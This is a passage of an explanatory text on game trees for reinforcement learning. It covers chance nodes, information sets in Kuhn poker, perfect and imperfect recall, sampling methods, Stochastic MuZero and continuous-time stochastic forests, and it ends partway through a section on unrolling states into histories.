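In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players* (1967), the economist John Harsanyi found a way to draw a game of incomplete information as a tree. The game opens with a lottery, treated as a move by Nature, that settles the unknown facts, and each player sees only part of the result. Everyone knows the lottery's probabilities, so the new game technically has complete information. The players are now uncertain about Nature's earlier move instead of about the rules. In an example from Ohio State's lecture notes *Bayesian Games*, a rival's costs may be high or low, and Nature chooses between the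 two at the start of the tree.

The earlier market-entry game shows how this can change a decision. The firm gets 1 if it stays out, 2 if it enters and the rival cooperates, and 0 if the rival starts a price war. Before, the firm could rely on cooperation, because a price war would hurt the rival too. Now suppose that the rival is "tough" with probability $p$ and would prefer a price war. The tree opens with a chance node that determines the rival's type, and only the rival sees the outcome. If the firm enters, its expected payoff is

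$$(1 - p) \times 2 + p \times 0 = 2(1 - p)$$

This is more than 1 when $p$ is below 1/2, so the firm should enter only if it thinks the rival is more likely to be ordinary than tough.

The lottery doesn't have to correspond to a real event, since $p$ only describes what the firm believes about the rival's character. But the method does assume, as most of Harsanyi's paper does, that each player's beliefs follow from the same basic probability distribution, given what that player knows. Suppose the firm thinks the rival is tough with probability 0.3, but the rival is sure that the firm's estimate is 0.6. One lottery with publicly known odds can't represent both beliefs.

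### Chance nodes in a program

In OpenSpiel, chance nodes have their own branch in the loop described earlier. A shortened version in the programming language Python looks like this:

```python
while not state.is_terminal():
    if state.is_chance_node():
        outcomes, probs = zip(*state.chance_outcomes())
        move = np.random.choice(outcomes, p=probs)
    else:
        move = policy(state)
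    state.apply_action(move)
```

At a chance node, `chance_outcomes()` returns a list of outcomes with their probabilities, and the program draws one at random. The rest of the loop is the same as in a game without chance. Tic-tac-toe begins at a player's node, while Leduc poker begins at a chance node because OpenSpiel has to deal a card before anyone can act.

The same list also supports exact calculation. Expectiminimax finds the value after every outcome on the list instead of drawing one, multiplies each value by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. This requires a list short enough to go through and probabilities the programmer knows, which is reasonable for dice and cards but not for many other learning environments. OpenSpiel also has partial support for games that generate their randomness internally, without explicit chance nodes.

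## How does the tree show what a player does not know?

Unlike a chess or backgammon player, a poker player doesn't know which node of the tree the game has reached, because the history includes the opponent's hidden cards. To show what a player doesn't know, game theorists group the nodes that the player can't tell apart.

### Kuhn poker

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* reduces poker to a game small enough to solve by hand, now known as Kuhn poker. The deck has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Two players each pay an ante of one unit and draw one card. They then take turns passing or betting one more unit. A player who faces a bet can fold and lose the ante, or call by matching the bet. The player with the higher card wins two units from the other player after a call, or one unit if both players pass.

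The betting can go in five ways:

- pass, pass
- pass, bet, fold
- pass, bet, call
- bet, fold
- bet, call

There are six deals, since the first player can hold any of three cards and the second player either of the other two. Each deal has four decision points (at the start, after a pass, after a bet, and after a pass followed by a bet) and five possible endings. The tree therefore has 6 × 4 = 24 decision nodes and 6 × 5 = 30 leaves. Dealing the cards one at a time adds four chance nodes.

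On one branch, chance deals the first player the 2, with probability 1/3, and then deals the second player the 1, with probability 1/2. The first player passes, the second bets, and the first calls. This is the history (2, 1, pass, bet, call), and at its leaf the payoffs are 2 for the first player and −2 for the second.

### Information sets

When the first player decides whether to call in that branch, it knows that it holds the 2 and that the second player has bet. The history could be (2, 1, pass, bet) or (2, 3, pass, bet). These two histories form an information set.

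Formally, the definition of the game gains one more component. For each player $i$, it divides the histories where $i$ moves into information sets, with each history in exactly one set. On its turn, the player learns which set the game has reached, but not which history in the set. The same actions must be legal at every history in a set $I$:

$$A(h) = A(h') \quad \text{for all } h, h' \in I$$

Without this rule, players could learn hidden facts from their own options. For example, if the first player could call only when the opponent held the 1, being able to call would reveal the opponent's card, and the two histories would belong in separate sets.

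A policy gives one set of probabilities for each information set, so a first player holding the 2 has to call equally often whether the opponent holds the 1 or the 3. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets, six for each player, because each player can hold any of three cards at either of two points in the betting. Each set contains two histories, one for each card the opponent could hold. In chess, every information set contains just one history, which is the formal meaning of perfect information.

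Information sets depend only on what the rules let a player observe, not on what the player could infer from the opponent's policy, so they stay the same when that policy changes.

### Why backward induction fails

Backward induction finds the best action at each history separately. Suppose the second player holds the 2 and faces a bet. If the first player has the 1, the second should call and win two units. If the first player has the 3, the second should fold and lose one unit instead of two. But these two histories are in the same information set, so the second player can't treat them differently.

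If we ignored the information sets and applied backward induction, we would get the solution for a game with the cards face up. The player with the higher card would win one unit in every deal, and the game would be worth 0 on average. That is the wrong value for Kuhn poker, and players could not follow the resulting policies without seeing each other's cards.

To choose one action for the whole set, the second player needs to know how likely each history is. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the first player bets at the start when holding the 1, and $\gamma$ the probability when holding the 3. The two deals are equally likely, so the second player's expected payoff from calling is

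$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \gamma} \times 2 + \frac{\gamma}{\alpha + \gamma} \times (-2)$$

Folding gives −1, so calling is better when $\alpha > \gamma/3$. The best action late in the game therefore depends on the first player's policy at the start, which backward induction hasn't computed yet.

Guessing the earlier policy and then correcting the guess can cycle. If the second player always calls with the 2, a bluff with the 1 always loses two units, while passing loses only one, so the first player should never bluff. The second player should then always fold the 2 against a bet. But then a bluff wins one unit against the 2 and loses two against the 3, averaging −1/2, which is better than the −1 from passing. So the first player should always bluff, and the second should go back to calling.

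This cycle stops if the second player calls with the 2 exactly one-third of the time, because the first player then loses one unit on average whether it bluffs with the 1 or passes. Kuhn found that the second player has only one equilibrium policy, in which it also bluffs one-third of the time when it holds the 1 and the first player passes. The first player has many equilibrium policies, one for each value of $\gamma$ from 0 to 1, in which it bluffs with probability $\gamma/3$ and calls with the 2 with probability $\gamma/3 + 1/3$.

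The simplest case is $\gamma = 0$, in which the first player always passes at the start. The average payoffs are then:

| First player's card | Second player's card | What happens | Average payoff to first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Both pass | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | Second bets, first folds | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | Second bluffs 1/3 of the time, first calls 1/3 of the bluffs | 2/3 |
| 2 | 3 | Second bets, first calls 1/3 of the time | −4/3 |
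| 3 | 1 | Second bluffs 1/3 of the time, first calls every bluff | 4/3 |
| 3 | 2 | Both pass | 1 |

The payoffs add up to −1/3. Dividing by the six equally likely deals gives −1/18, the value of the game to the first player. Kuhn suggested that the first player is at a disadvantage because it has to take the initiative.

### Two ways to randomise

A pure strategy is a complete plan that gives one action for each of a player's information sets. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws one before play begins. A behaviour strategy has a separate probability distribution over actions at each information set, so it is the same as a policy in reinforcement learning.

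Behaviour strategies are much more compact than mixed strategies. In Kuhn poker, a plan for the second player specifies a reply to a pass and a reply to a bet for each of three cards. Each reply is one of two actions, so there are four combinations per card and $4^3 = 64$ plans. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to every plan, while a behaviour strategy needs only six probabilities, one for each information set.

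A behaviour strategy can do everything a mixed strategy can if the player has perfect recall, meaning that it never forgets what it once knew or did. To define this formally, let $X_i(h)$ be the list of information sets that player $i$ has reached along history $h$, including the present one, and the actions it took at them, in order. Player $i$ has perfect recall if

$$X_i(h) = X_i(h')$$

whenever $h$ and $h'$ are in the same information set of player $i$. The first player in Kuhn poker meets this condition. At both (2, 1, pass, bet) and (2, 3, pass, bet), its record is that it saw the 2, passed, and then faced a bet. As *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) points out, a player can have perfect recall and still not know what chance or the other players have done.

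Kuhn proved in his 1953 paper that for every mixed strategy of a player with perfect recall, some behaviour strategy gives every leaf the same probability, whatever the other players do. To construct it, let $w(h)$ be the total probability of the plans that agree with all the player's own moves in $h$. At information set $I$, the behaviour strategy chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_i(a \mid I) = \frac{w(h, a)}{w(h)}$$

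for any $h$ in $I$ with $w(h) > 0$. Perfect recall is what makes this work. The player has made the same moves at every history in $I$, so the fraction is the same whichever history we use. Multiplying the fractions along a path cancels the intermediate terms and gives back the probability under the original mixed strategy.

For example, suppose the first player holds the 2 and uses a mixed strategy with three plans: bet with probability 1/4, pass and then fold if the opponent bets with probability 1/2, and pass and then call if the opponent bets with probability 1/4. In the matching behaviour strategy, the player bets first with probability 1/4. If the player passes and then faces a bet, the player calls with probability $(1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3$.

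Different mixed strategies can lead to the same behaviour. Two of the twelve basic optimal mixed strategies on Kuhn's list for the first player bluff one-sixth of the time with the 1, call half the time with the 2, and bet half the time with the 3. In one, the plan that bluffs with the 1 folds with the 2, while in the other, it calls with the 2. A player holds only one card in each game, so nobody could observe the difference.

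If a learner remembers its own observations and actions, a condition called perfect recall, Kuhn's theorem implies that no mixed strategy does better than the best ordinary policy, so reinforcement learning researchers can train ordinary policies. Lanctot and colleagues also describe perfect recall as important for guaranteeing that exact tabular algorithms converge.

### When a player forgets

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who has to leave a highway at the second exit to get home. Getting home is worth 4, the first exit leads to a dangerous area worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one. Both decisions therefore belong to one information set, even though one comes after the other on the same path.

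The driver has only two complete plans. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1, so no mixed strategy can give more than 1. A behaviour strategy can do better because it makes a new random choice at each exit. If the driver continues with probability $p$ each time, the expected payoff is

$$4p(1 - p) + p^2$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. So without perfect recall, the two ways of randomising are no longer equally good.

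The driver may also want to change his plan on the road, although he has learned nothing new. Suppose he plans to exit with probability 1/3. He then reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so whenever he comes to an exit, it is the first with probability 3/5. If he recalculates the best policy at that point, assuming he will also follow it at any later exit, he will want to exit with probability 2/3.

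If he instead assumes that he will follow the original plan at the other exit whatever he does now, exiting and continuing both have an expected payoff of 8/5, so he has no reason to change his mind. Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning intuitive and don't firmly choose between them.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations, but that the example contains no paradox. Itzhak Gilboa argued in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* that modellers can and should describe decision problems so that no path passes through the same information set twice. One way to guarantee this is to assume that players always know how many actions have been taken, as *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) does.

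Players can still forget things under that assumption, and then a mixed strategy can be better than any behaviour strategy. Suppose two partners in separate rooms each choose heads or tails, and an opponent secretly chooses one too. The partners win if all three choices match. If we model the partners as one player, that player makes the second choice without remembering the first.

The partners can win half the time by agreeing in advance to both choose heads or both choose tails, each with probability 1/2. This is a mixed strategy. If they randomise separately, they can guarantee winning only a quarter of the time.

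This game has no equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Whatever the opponent does, the partners' best reply is for both to make the same choice with certainty, and the opponent can then beat them by choosing the other side. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) gives another zero-sum game with no such equilibrium.

Kovařík and colleagues argue that no real game against people can force players to forget, so most research on extensive-form games assumes perfect recall. According to *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025), researchers still model forgetting to represent teams and, most prominently, to replace a large game with a smaller one in which players forget some details. But solving games with imperfect recall is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on all of them.

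### Simultaneous moves as hidden turns

Information sets also let a tree represent simultaneous moves as turns taken in sequence, with the first move hidden. In Lanctot and colleagues' version of rock-paper-scissors, the first player writes down a choice and puts the paper face down before the second player chooses. The second player could then be at any of three nodes, which form one information set. The tree has four decision nodes and nine leaves, but only two information sets.

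More generally, suppose $N$ agents each choose one of $A$ actions. The first agent has one node, the second has $A$, the third has $A^2$, and so on. For $A > 1$, the number of decision nodes is

$$1 + A + A^2 + \cdots + A^{N-1} = \frac{A^N - 1}{A - 1}$$

and there are $A^N$ leaves. Ten agents with five actions each need 2,441,406 decision nodes and 9,765,625 leaves for a single round, although each agent has only one information set.

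Most of this size comes from the number of combinations of actions, not from ordering the agents. A single node where all ten agents act together would still have 9,765,625 branches. Taking turns increases the number of nodes by about a quarter in this example, and nearly doubles it when each agent has two actions. It also lengthens play from $T$ rounds to $NT$ turns.

The order of the hidden turns is arbitrary. Ten agents can move in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ orders, all of which describe the same strategic situation. The nodes partway through a round also don't correspond to any moment in the real game. If two characters in a video game try to enter the same square at once, the program can't determine where either character ends up when only the first hidden turn has been taken. It has to store the first choice and update the game only after the last agent has chosen.

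OpenSpiel has a separate kind of node for simultaneous moves, where one transition contains an action from every player. Lanctot and colleagues give three reasons for this, including that multi-agent reinforcement learning has traditionally treated simultaneous games separately, and that the simultaneous form is slightly more general, since dummy moves let it represent turn-based games too.

Their other reason is that dynamic programming can sometimes solve simultaneous games. This method works out the value of each state from the values of the states after it. Suppose two players in a zero-sum game see each other's choices after every round. A program can start from the final round, make a table of the values that follow each pair of actions, find the table's equilibrium, and use the equilibrium's value in the round before. This works because everything hidden during a round becomes known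 when the round ends. In poker, the cards stay hidden from one decision to the next, so the method doesn't apply.

OpenSpiel's programming interface still has separate checks for chance nodes, nodes where one player acts, and simultaneous nodes. In a tutorial from Gambit, a software package for computing equilibria, the single command `state.apply_actions([0, 1])` plays a whole round of OpenSpiel's rock-paper-scissors, with rock for one player and paper for the other. Some algorithms need players to take turns, including OpenSpiel's version of fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly finds a best reply to the others' average past policies. For these algorithms, `LoadGameAsTurnBased(game)` converts a simultaneous game by replacing each simultaneous move by $n$ players with $n$ turns.

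## Where do chance nodes fall short as a model of a learning environment?

Many learning environments lack the short lists of outcomes and known probabilities that dice and cards have. A robot's wheels may slip with a probability that nobody has measured, and its sensors may return slightly different numbers every time. Some random processes also change continuously instead of in separate steps, which causes problems even for purely theoretical work.

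### Stated and sampled probabilities

A chance node lists the probability of each outcome, but a reinforcement learning agent usually has only a simulator or the real world, which returns one outcome at a time. In the earlier slippery floor example, the agent sees whether the robot moves or stays put, but not the probability of 0.8.

The agent can estimate this probability by trying repeatedly. The typical error after $n$ tries is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / n}$, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many tries. The error is 0.04 after 100 tries and 0.004 after 10,000.

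Often the agent doesn't need the estimate at all. Let $Q(s, a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing as well as possible afterwards. A program that has the probabilities can compute it by averaging over every next state:

$$Q(s, a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a) \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \right]$$

Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning methods, replaces the sum with whichever next state the simulator returned:

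$$Q(s, a) \leftarrow Q(s, a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a) \right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size. Lanctot and colleagues use the same update for games, with the maximum taken over legal actions only. The update no longer needs the transition probabilities $T$, because common outcomes move the estimate more often than rare ones, so it settles near the right average.

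Policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, have a different way to avoid needing $P$. They take the logarithm of a run's probability, which turns the product of $\pi$ and $P$ factors into a sum. The $P$ terms don't depend on the policy, so they drop out of the gradient.

Other computations do need the list. For example, to find the exact best response to a fixed set of opponents, a program has to weight each history in an information set by the probability that chance and the other players lead there. Exact exploitability also needs the list, because it measures how much best-responding opponents could gain.

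| Computation | With the list of probabilities | With samples only |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff of fixed policies | Exact | An average, with some error |
| Best response to fixed policies | Exact | A trained policy that may miss better replies |
| Exploitability | Exact | Usually an underestimate |
| Q-learning and policy gradients | List not needed | Samples are enough |
| Monte Carlo tree search | List not needed | Samples are enough if the simulator can return to a saved state |

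Best responses are harder to estimate from samples than averages are, because they involve taking a maximum. Suppose two actions are both fair bets that pay 1 or −1, so each is worth 0. If a program tries each action once and keeps the higher result, that result is 1 with probability 3/4, so it averages 1/2 instead of 0. More tries shrink this bias but don't remove it.

A program can avoid the bias by choosing its reply with one set of samples and measuring the payoff with another. This estimates what that reply earns, but a better reply may exist. Lanctot and colleagues note that ordinary single-agent algorithms can find approximate best responses by training against opponents whose policies stay fixed. If the training doesn't find the best reply, the opponents look harder to exploit than they are.

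The tree is still an accurate description of the environment, because the slippery floor has definite probabilities whether or not the learner knows them. But algorithms written for trees often read those probabilities directly, and a learner may not have them.

OpenSpiel mostly uses explicit chance nodes, which record each random outcome in the history. It only partly supports implicit randomness, which a game generates inside its own code. When randomness is implicit, two runs with the same recorded actions can end in different states, so the actions no longer identify a node. This doesn't affect Q-learning, but a program that tried to visit every node would reach only one arbitrary outcome.

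### Too many outcomes to list

Sometimes we know the odds perfectly and still can't go through the outcomes. In two-player Texas hold'em, each player starts with two private cards from a 52-card deck. The number of possible deals is

$$\binom{52}{2}\binom{50}{2} = 1{,}326 \times 1{,}225 = 1{,}624{,}350$$

Five shared cards follow in groups of three, one and one. Including these, there are $1{,}624{,}350 \times 17{,}296 \times 45 \times 44$, or about $5.6 \times 10^{13}$, ways to deal the cards, not counting the different ways the betting can go.

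Dealing one card at a time keeps every chance node to 52 outcomes or fewer, but it makes the tree larger. The private deal then has $52 \times 51 \times 50 \times 49 = 6{,}497{,}400$ paths, four times as many as before, because the tree distinguishes the order in which each player's two cards arrive.

Programs usually get around this by sampling. OpenSpiel's Monte Carlo tree search draws one outcome each time it passes through a chance node, using the node's probabilities. This works well in backgammon, where a few hundred visits will cover all 21 rolls many times.

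Chance nodes work less well when the search rarely samples the same outcome twice. If a program passes 1,000 times through a single node for the hold'em deal, the expected number of pairs of visits with the same deal is only about 0.3. Almost every visit opens a new branch that the search never returns to, so the program learns very little about what to do after any particular deal. Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues call such games densely stochastic and designed the sampling method described earlier for them.

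### The noise that sampling adds

Sampling adds variance to payoff estimates. If payoffs have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent samples has a typical error of $\sigma / \sqrt{n}$.

Even in Kuhn poker, estimating the value of the game by sampling takes many samples. Under the equilibrium policies in the earlier table, a program can compute the value exactly by going through all six deals. If it samples deals instead, it needs about 11,600 of them to bring the typical error down to 0.01, because the variance across deals is about 1.16. If it also samples the players' actions, it needs about 13,900, so most of the noise comes from the cards.

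In larger games, sampling can still be more efficient. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a method for computing equilibria that many poker programs use, repeatedly goes through the tree and shifts each policy towards actions that would have done better. In Kuhn poker, the program visits 30 leaves in a full pass, but only five if it draws one deal per pass. In hold'em, drawing all the cards in advance reduces the work per pass by a factor of about $5.6 \times 10^{13}$, but the program needs more passes.

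The sampled updates are still right on average. Let $p(d)$ be the probability of deal $d$, and let $x(d)$ be what that deal would contribute to an update before weighting. The full update is

$$\sum_d p(d)\, x(d)$$

which is simply the average of $x(d)$ when deals occur with their true probabilities. The program can therefore use $x(d)$ for the deal it drew and never look up $p(d)$. If it draws deals with some other probabilities $q(d)$, perhaps to see rare situations more often, it has to multiply by $p(d)/q(d)$. Then it needs to know the odds again, at least for the deals it draws.

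Lanctot and colleagues include two methods in OpenSpiel that sample more than the cards. Outcome sampling follows one complete play from root to leaf. This takes little computation, but the results are noisy because the program divides them by the probability of the sampled actions. If an action is drawn with probability 0.01, its result is multiplied by 100. External sampling draws the cards and the opponents' actions but tries all of the learner's own actions. It provably needs only a constant factor more passes than the full method, and each pass takes much less computation.

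A program can also reduce the noise by sampling only some of the cards. For example, it can draw the shared cards at random but consider every private hand. Ranking the hands by strength often lets the program evaluate $n$ hands against every possible opposing hand in about $n$ steps, rather than the roughly $n^2$ needed to compare each pair.

*Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* treats the sampling scheme as a separate component. Researchers can take a method designed for exact calculations, replace the exact quantities with estimates, and later substitute better ones without redesigning the method.

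### Sensor noise

Listing each outcome with its probability works for cards, which have a finite number of outcomes, but not for continuous quantities. For example, if a robot's distance sensor returns the true distance plus a random error that follows a bell curve, the reading can be any real number, and each exact number has probability zero.

This breaks the finite definition of a game. Lanctot and colleagues, for instance, require finite sets of actions and histories. The repair is to describe the noise with a probability density $f$, which assigns probabilities to ranges of readings, and to replace the sum at a chance node with an integral:

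$$v(h) = \int f(x \mid h)\, v(h, x)\, dx$$

We can also round the readings, as digital sensors already do. A 12-bit sensor has 4,096 possible readings, which an ordinary chance node can represent. But ten readings in a row have $4{,}096^{10}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{36}$, which is too many to enumerate.

The number of possible readings hardly matters when a program only estimates the average payoff of fixed policies. The error after $n$ samples is $\sigma / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the payoffs, so it is the same for six outcomes as for a continuum with the same $\sigma$. Search is harder with continuous noise because it will never draw exactly the same reading twice.

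### Learning the chance outcomes

An agent that lacks a list of outcomes can try to build one from experience. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a model of its environment without knowing the rules and uses it to search ahead. But the model is deterministic, so it predicts only one result for each action.

That can mislead the search. Suppose an agent can accept a guaranteed payoff of 0.7 or enter a room that is equally likely to contain a prize or a trap. Once inside, the agent sees which object is there and can take it or leave it. Taking the prize is worth 1, taking the trap is worth −1, and leaving either is worth 0. A sensible agent takes only prizes, so entering is worth 1/2 on average, and it should accept the 0.7.

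Suppose the agent learns a model that predicts rewards from its own actions alone. In its past experience, "enter, then take" always earned 1, because the agent never took a trap. The model therefore gives this plan a value of 1, and the agent enters. The model is wrong because it leaves out the random event that determined whether the agent took the object. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies this bias and corrects it by averaging over the random event before choosing the next action, as a chance node does.

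The same paper found that MuZero nevertheless did surprisingly well in random environments. One reason is that its search spends less time on actions to which the learned policy assigns low probability. Chance nodes also add branches to the tree, which leaves less time to look far ahead.

Ozair, Li and colleagues trained a network to sort the possible effects of an action into a set of discrete codes, then searched over both the codes and the agent's actions (*Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, 2021). Stochastic MuZero, which followed in 2022, splits each step in two (Schrittwieser, *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, 2022). The agent's action first leads to an "afterstate", such as a backgammon board after a move but before the next roll. A chance outcome then leads to the next state.

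The program learns its chance nodes from samples. During training, one network maps what happened next to one code from a fixed set, and another learns to predict each code's probability from the afterstate alone. The program's search then alternates between decision nodes, where it selects an action, and chance nodes, where it draws a code with the predicted probabilities.

In backgammon, the learned model used 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, without being told about dice. Schrittwieser also reports that it outperformed the Grandmaster setting of GNUbg, a strong backgammon program, while searching far fewer positions. In Go, which has no randomness, the model used only one outcome and played as well as MuZero.

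The third test was 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. Stochastic MuZero averaged about 510,000 points, which *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) describes as comparable to other learning methods. Schrittwieser thinks it outperformed earlier programs, and points out that the best of them relied on a simulator of the real game.

A fixed set of codes can't give every sensor reading its own outcome, so the model has to group readings. Hidden information is a separate problem. The odds of hidden cards depend partly on the opponent's policy, as in the earlier poker example, so the learned probabilities can become wrong when that policy changes. This limits Schrittwieser's suggestion that the method can handle hidden cards because they look random to the agent.

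Later researchers combined Stochastic MuZero with Gumbel methods, which make training more efficient. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) applies a related version to a block puzzle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Stochastic MuZero as part of a growing family of planning systems that extends beyond board games, and suggests wireless networks as one use.

### Which events have probabilities

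Continuous outcomes also raise a mathematical problem that neither sampling nor learning addresses. Suppose a sensor reading is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that it falls in an interval is the interval's length, but under the usual axioms of mathematics, no one can extend this rule consistently to every set of numbers, so some sets have no probability. If a policy turned left exactly when the reading fell in such a set, its probability of turning left and its expected payoff would be undefined.

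A modeller therefore has to specify which sets of outcomes are events, meaning that they have a probability. Rapsch (2024) argues in *Decision making in stochastic extensive form I* that events, rather than single outcomes, matter to a decision-maker, since single outcomes may all have probability zero. Treating more sets as events allows finer distinctions but leaves fewer ways to assign probabilities consistently.

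If Nature is a player, the modeller also has to choose these events for Nature's actions, and then check that the players' policies still produce payoffs with well-defined averages. This is manageable in games with discrete time steps. *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (Rapsch, 2024) shows that a Nature player can reproduce any discrete-time random process whose possible values form a reasonably well-behaved space, such as the real numbers. Noisy sensors are therefore a problem for the finite textbook definition, but not for game trees in general.

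### When there is no next moment

A more basic problem in continuous time is that a rule for what to do at every moment may not determine what happens. Suppose a player chooses 0 at each moment if every earlier choice was 0, and otherwise chooses 1. With separate time steps, the player starts with 0 and chooses 0 forever.

In continuous time, the player could also choose 0 up to and including noon and 1 at every later moment. At noon, every earlier choice was 0, so the rule requires 0. At any moment after noon, some earlier choice was already 1, so the rule requires 1. The player never breaks the rule because there is no first moment at which they choose 1. The switch could follow any other time instead of noon, so the rule allows infinitely many outcomes.

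*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (Rapsch, 2025) gives a two-player version of this example. One possible repair is to allow only paths that keep each value for at least a short time, but this leaves the plan "choose 1 at time zero and 0 at every later time" with no outcome.

The tree works properly only if every policy the rules allow leads to exactly one outcome. For games built from actions over time, Rapsch proves that this requires the relevant moments to be well-ordered, meaning that any collection of them has an earliest member. Whole seconds meet this condition, but continuous time doesn't, since the moments after noon have no earliest member.

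This affects Nature too. Brownian motion, a standard model of continuous random movement, changes during every interval, however short. To produce it, a Nature player with perfect recall would have to choose a new value at every instant based on the whole path so far, and the rules would again allow policies that lead to no outcome or to more than one. Nature can still play a process that jumps and then stays constant for a while.

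We could instead let Nature forget its past choices, so that each of its policies again leads to a unique outcome. Rapsch finds this odd because memory has nothing to do with generating noise. This approach also doesn't explain how the real players' choices can depend on what they have observed of the noise.

### A forest instead of a chance player

Rapsch instead removes the Nature player. A single random draw at the start selects a scenario $\omega$, which determines every random outcome in the game. Each scenario has its own decision tree, and together the trees form a stochastic decision forest. The players don't see the draw, but they may learn more about it as the game goes on.

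The simplest example in Rapsch's first paper has two scenarios and two successive choices between two options. Suppose a robot chooses one of two corridors and then a slow or fast speed. The floor is dry in scenario $\omega_1$ and wet in $\omega_2$. Each scenario's tree has four outcomes and three decision points, one for the corridor and one for the speed in each corridor, so the forest has eight outcomes and six decision points.

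The definition also needs to link matching decision points in different trees. Rapsch calls each link a random move. The robot's choice of corridor is one random move, which covers both the dry and the wet tree. The speed choices in the two corridors are two more random moves.

What the robot knows at each random move determines which plans it can follow:

- If it never learns about the floor, it makes the same choice in both scenarios, and has $2^3 = 8$ plans.
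- If it feels the floor after entering a corridor, it can choose a speed for each scenario, and has $2 \times 4 \times 4 = 32$ plans.
- If it knows about the floor from the start, it has $4^3 = 64$ plans.

With two scenarios, an ordinary tree can represent the same game by starting with a chance node for the floor, much like Harsanyi's lottery. The forest becomes useful when a scenario is an entire path of Brownian motion. A single draw selects the whole path, so it doesn't have to be generated moment by moment. The trees can also differ, so one corridor might be available only in some scenarios.

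### What this means for continuous-time games

In the forest, players can act at separate times while noise changes continuously. For example, traders might make decisions once a second while a price follows Brownian motion. Their policies then lead to exactly one outcome in each scenario.

A game tree, with or without chance nodes, doesn't let players act at every instant, because their choices have to determine what happens. Researchers who study continuous-time games often avoid this problem by allowing only strategies for which their equations have a unique solution. Rapsch objects that whether a choice is available then depends on later decisions.

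Rapsch's thesis instead treats these games as limits of games with shorter and shorter time steps, but the order of events can be lost in the limit. Suppose Alice leaves a market after 1/1,024 of a second and Bob, having seen her go, leaves after 1/512. If we keep halving both times, Alice always leaves first, but in the limit both leave at time zero. The thesis therefore extends the time axis so that several events can happen in order at the same instant.

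Most reinforcement learning environments advance in separate steps, so this problem does not arise. However, Rapsch lists reinforcement learning among the fields that use continuous random processes, and in those cases the choice of time step becomes part of the model.

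## What does a learner lose when states are unrolled into histories?

In a state-based model, different sequences of moves can lead to the same state, and play can return to an earlier state. Neither can happen in a tree, because only one path leads to each node. Researchers call the conversion from states to a tree "unrolling". Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the model less compact, though better suited to many modern algorithms. A learner can need much more practice because of the added size.

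### How unrolling works

To unroll a model:

1. Make the starting state the root.
2. For each legal action at a node, add a branch with a new node at the end, and label that node with the resulting state. If the result is random, put a chance node in between.
3. Do this even if another node already has the same label.
4. Continue until every branch ends in a state where the game is over.

The third step makes the tree grow, and it is why the four-counter game has separate nodes for the move sequences (1, 2) and (2, 1). In *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)*, Milec, Samothrakis and colleagues (2026) describe the relationship as a map $\varphi$ from histories to states. Many histories can map to one state, and unrolling replaces the state with all of them.

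Suppose the pile starts with 30 counters instead of four. If $L(n)$ is the number of ways to play from a pile of $n$, then

$$L(n) = L(n-1) + L(n-2), \qquad L(0) = L(1) = 1$$

because the next player takes either one counter or two. These are the Fibonacci numbers, and $L(30) = 1{,}346{,}269$. The tree has that many leaves and 3,524,577 histories in total. A state only has to record how many counters are left, from 0 to 30, and whose turn it is, so there are at most 62. Two of these can't occur, since the first player always moves at 30 counters and the second player always moves at 29.

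Most of the tree is repetition. In it, 196,418 histories leave four counters, and each is the root of its own copy of the 12-node tree we solved earlier. These copies make up two-thirds of the tree. Each extra counter in the starting pile adds two states but makes the tree about 1.6 times as big. A starting pile of 100 counters gives at most 202 states but about $5.7 \times 10^{20}$ leaves.

Milec and colleagues give rough sizes for some familiar games:

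| Game | Positions | Leaves of the tree | Leaves per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | $10^3$ | $10^5$ | $10^2$ |
| Connect Four | $10^{13}$ | $10^{21}$ | $10^8$ |
| Othello | $10^{28}$ | $10^{58}$ | $10^{30}$ |
| Hex (11 × 11) | $10^{56}$ | $10^{98}$ | $10^{42}$ |

Merging saves far more in Hex than in tic-tac-toe. It doesn't make Hex small, though, and no table could hold $10^{56}$ positions.

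### Why value iteration and Q-learning need shared states

Value iteration is a form of the dynamic programming described earlier, in which each state's value comes from the states after it. In two-player zero-sum games with turns, OpenSpiel's version stores each value from the viewpoint of the player about to move (Lanctot and colleagues). For the counter game, this gives

$$V(n) = \max_{a \in \{1, 2\},\, a \le n} -V(n - a), \qquad V(0) = -1$$

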